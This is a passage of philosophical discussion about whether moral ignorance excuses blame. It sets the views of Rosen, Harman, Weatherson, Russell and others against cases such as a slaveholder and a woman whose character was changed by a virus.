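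Her resentment does not settle whether we may punish the lord. FitzPatrick and Levy connect blame with deserving bad treatment, which they think a person deserves only if we could reasonably have expected better of him. It might well be unfair to imprison somebody for violating a principle that nobody around him had thought of. Graham connects blame with guilt, resentment and indignation, and on that account the slave's reaction is good evidence that the lord is to blame. So there may be more than one kind of blame, and Mason (2024), in *Replies to Driver, Johnson King and Markovits*, describes the question as what sort of blame there can be when people are morally ignorant.

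### Bonnie's virus

On a wet Sunday, you have waited twenty minutes for a taxi with two small children and an armful of packages. When one stops for you, a stranger called Bonnie elbows you into the gutter and takes it. You meet her a week later, and she explains that she knew she had no right to the taxi but didn't think your interests counted for much.

Bonnie's doctor then tells you that she used to be a kind person. A rare virus has rewired her brain so that other people's interests no longer seem to give her reasons to do anything. She can still reason as well as anyone, and she has gone through the philosophical arguments for caring about others, from Plato to Kant, and found them all unconvincing. Rosen thinks she is ignorant of how much other people matter. On his view, she is not to blame for taking the taxi because she is not at fault for this ignorance. There may be a sound argument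 that would convince her, but we cannot fault her for not finding it, any more than we can fault earlier mathematicians for not proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

Russell agrees, provided that Bonnie now regards other people's interests as most of us regard the rule against eating peas with a spoon. Weatherson seems to think she is not blameless. Harman has not excused anyone in a comparable position. She thinks psychopaths, who do not care about others, are probably to blame for what they do, and that people can be to blame for a bad character they have through bad luck.

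Most of us probably feel less angry with Bonnie after hearing about the virus, but her ignorance may not be the reason. Suppose the virus had instead given her a taste for pushing people around, but left her convinced that you and your children mattered more than her hurry. She would have taken the taxi against her own better judgment, so premise 1 would not excuse her, yet we would be about as lenient as before. Now suppose there was no virus, and she slowly became selfish over years among selfish people. She would be just as ignorant and just as good at defending her views, but few of us would excuse her. We seem to be lenient with the original Bonnie because an illness suddenly replaced her character.

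Rosen's argument works only if Bonnie resembles ordinary selfish people, and he suggests that the normal causes of bad character are like her virus in every relevant respect. He admits that he has only asserted this. Even if he is right, we could infer that Bonnie is to blame after all, rather than that ordinary selfish people are not.

### Accepting the true standard and excusing those who miss it

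In the slaveholder case, Rosen accepts externalism about wrongness but rejects it about blame. On his view, the slaveholder acts wrongly because he violates a true moral principle, even though he had no realistic chance of discovering it. Whether he is to blame depends on what he believed and how he came to believe it. Zimmerman, by contrast, thinks ignorance affects both what we ought to do and how far we are to blame.

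Russell defends a similar combination, but his excuse is narrower and covers only people who did the best they could. He thinks it applies to men who called women "girls" before the middle of the twentieth century, and to people who ate meat until fairly recently. The excuse seems more plausible for these smaller wrongs than for slavery, partly because the people who committed them were less aware of hurting anyone.

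Weatherson's limited excuse and Russell's excuse are both external in the sense that a person does not qualify just by thinking that she does. Russell refuses to excuse Robespierre, who may have been sure that he was doing the best he could. So Weatherson's claim that moral norms do not depend on what anyone thinks they are does not by itself determine how generous our excuses should be.

*What is an excuse* (2018) proposes that different criteria guide judgments of wrongness and judgments of blame. But even if wrongness and blame were very closely connected, an act could be wrong but excused. Samuel Mason (2023), who is not the Mason who defends prospectivism, defines an act as wrong if it violates standards that a person would be blameworthy for violating *without an excuse*. By this definition, the lord's treatment of his slaves can be wrong even if he has an excuse.

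Separating wrongness from blame creates a problem for Weatherson's argument about Hannibal, in which he inferred that Hannibal had acted wrongly from the guilt Hannibal should feel. Rosen thinks that a father like Hannibal clearly treated his daughters unfairly but is not to blame, and so should feel something closer to regret. If Rosen is right, externalists cannot use guilt to identify the acts that violate the true principles, and they need another argument that those principles apply to people who cannot discover them.

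Excuses also don't help Zania decide what to do when she does not know whether she should prank one person to spare a hundred others. Harman allows that a person who is unsure may be blameless if she has no option that she is sure is permissible. Zania has no such option, but the excuse applies equally to both of her options, so it cannot help her choose between them.
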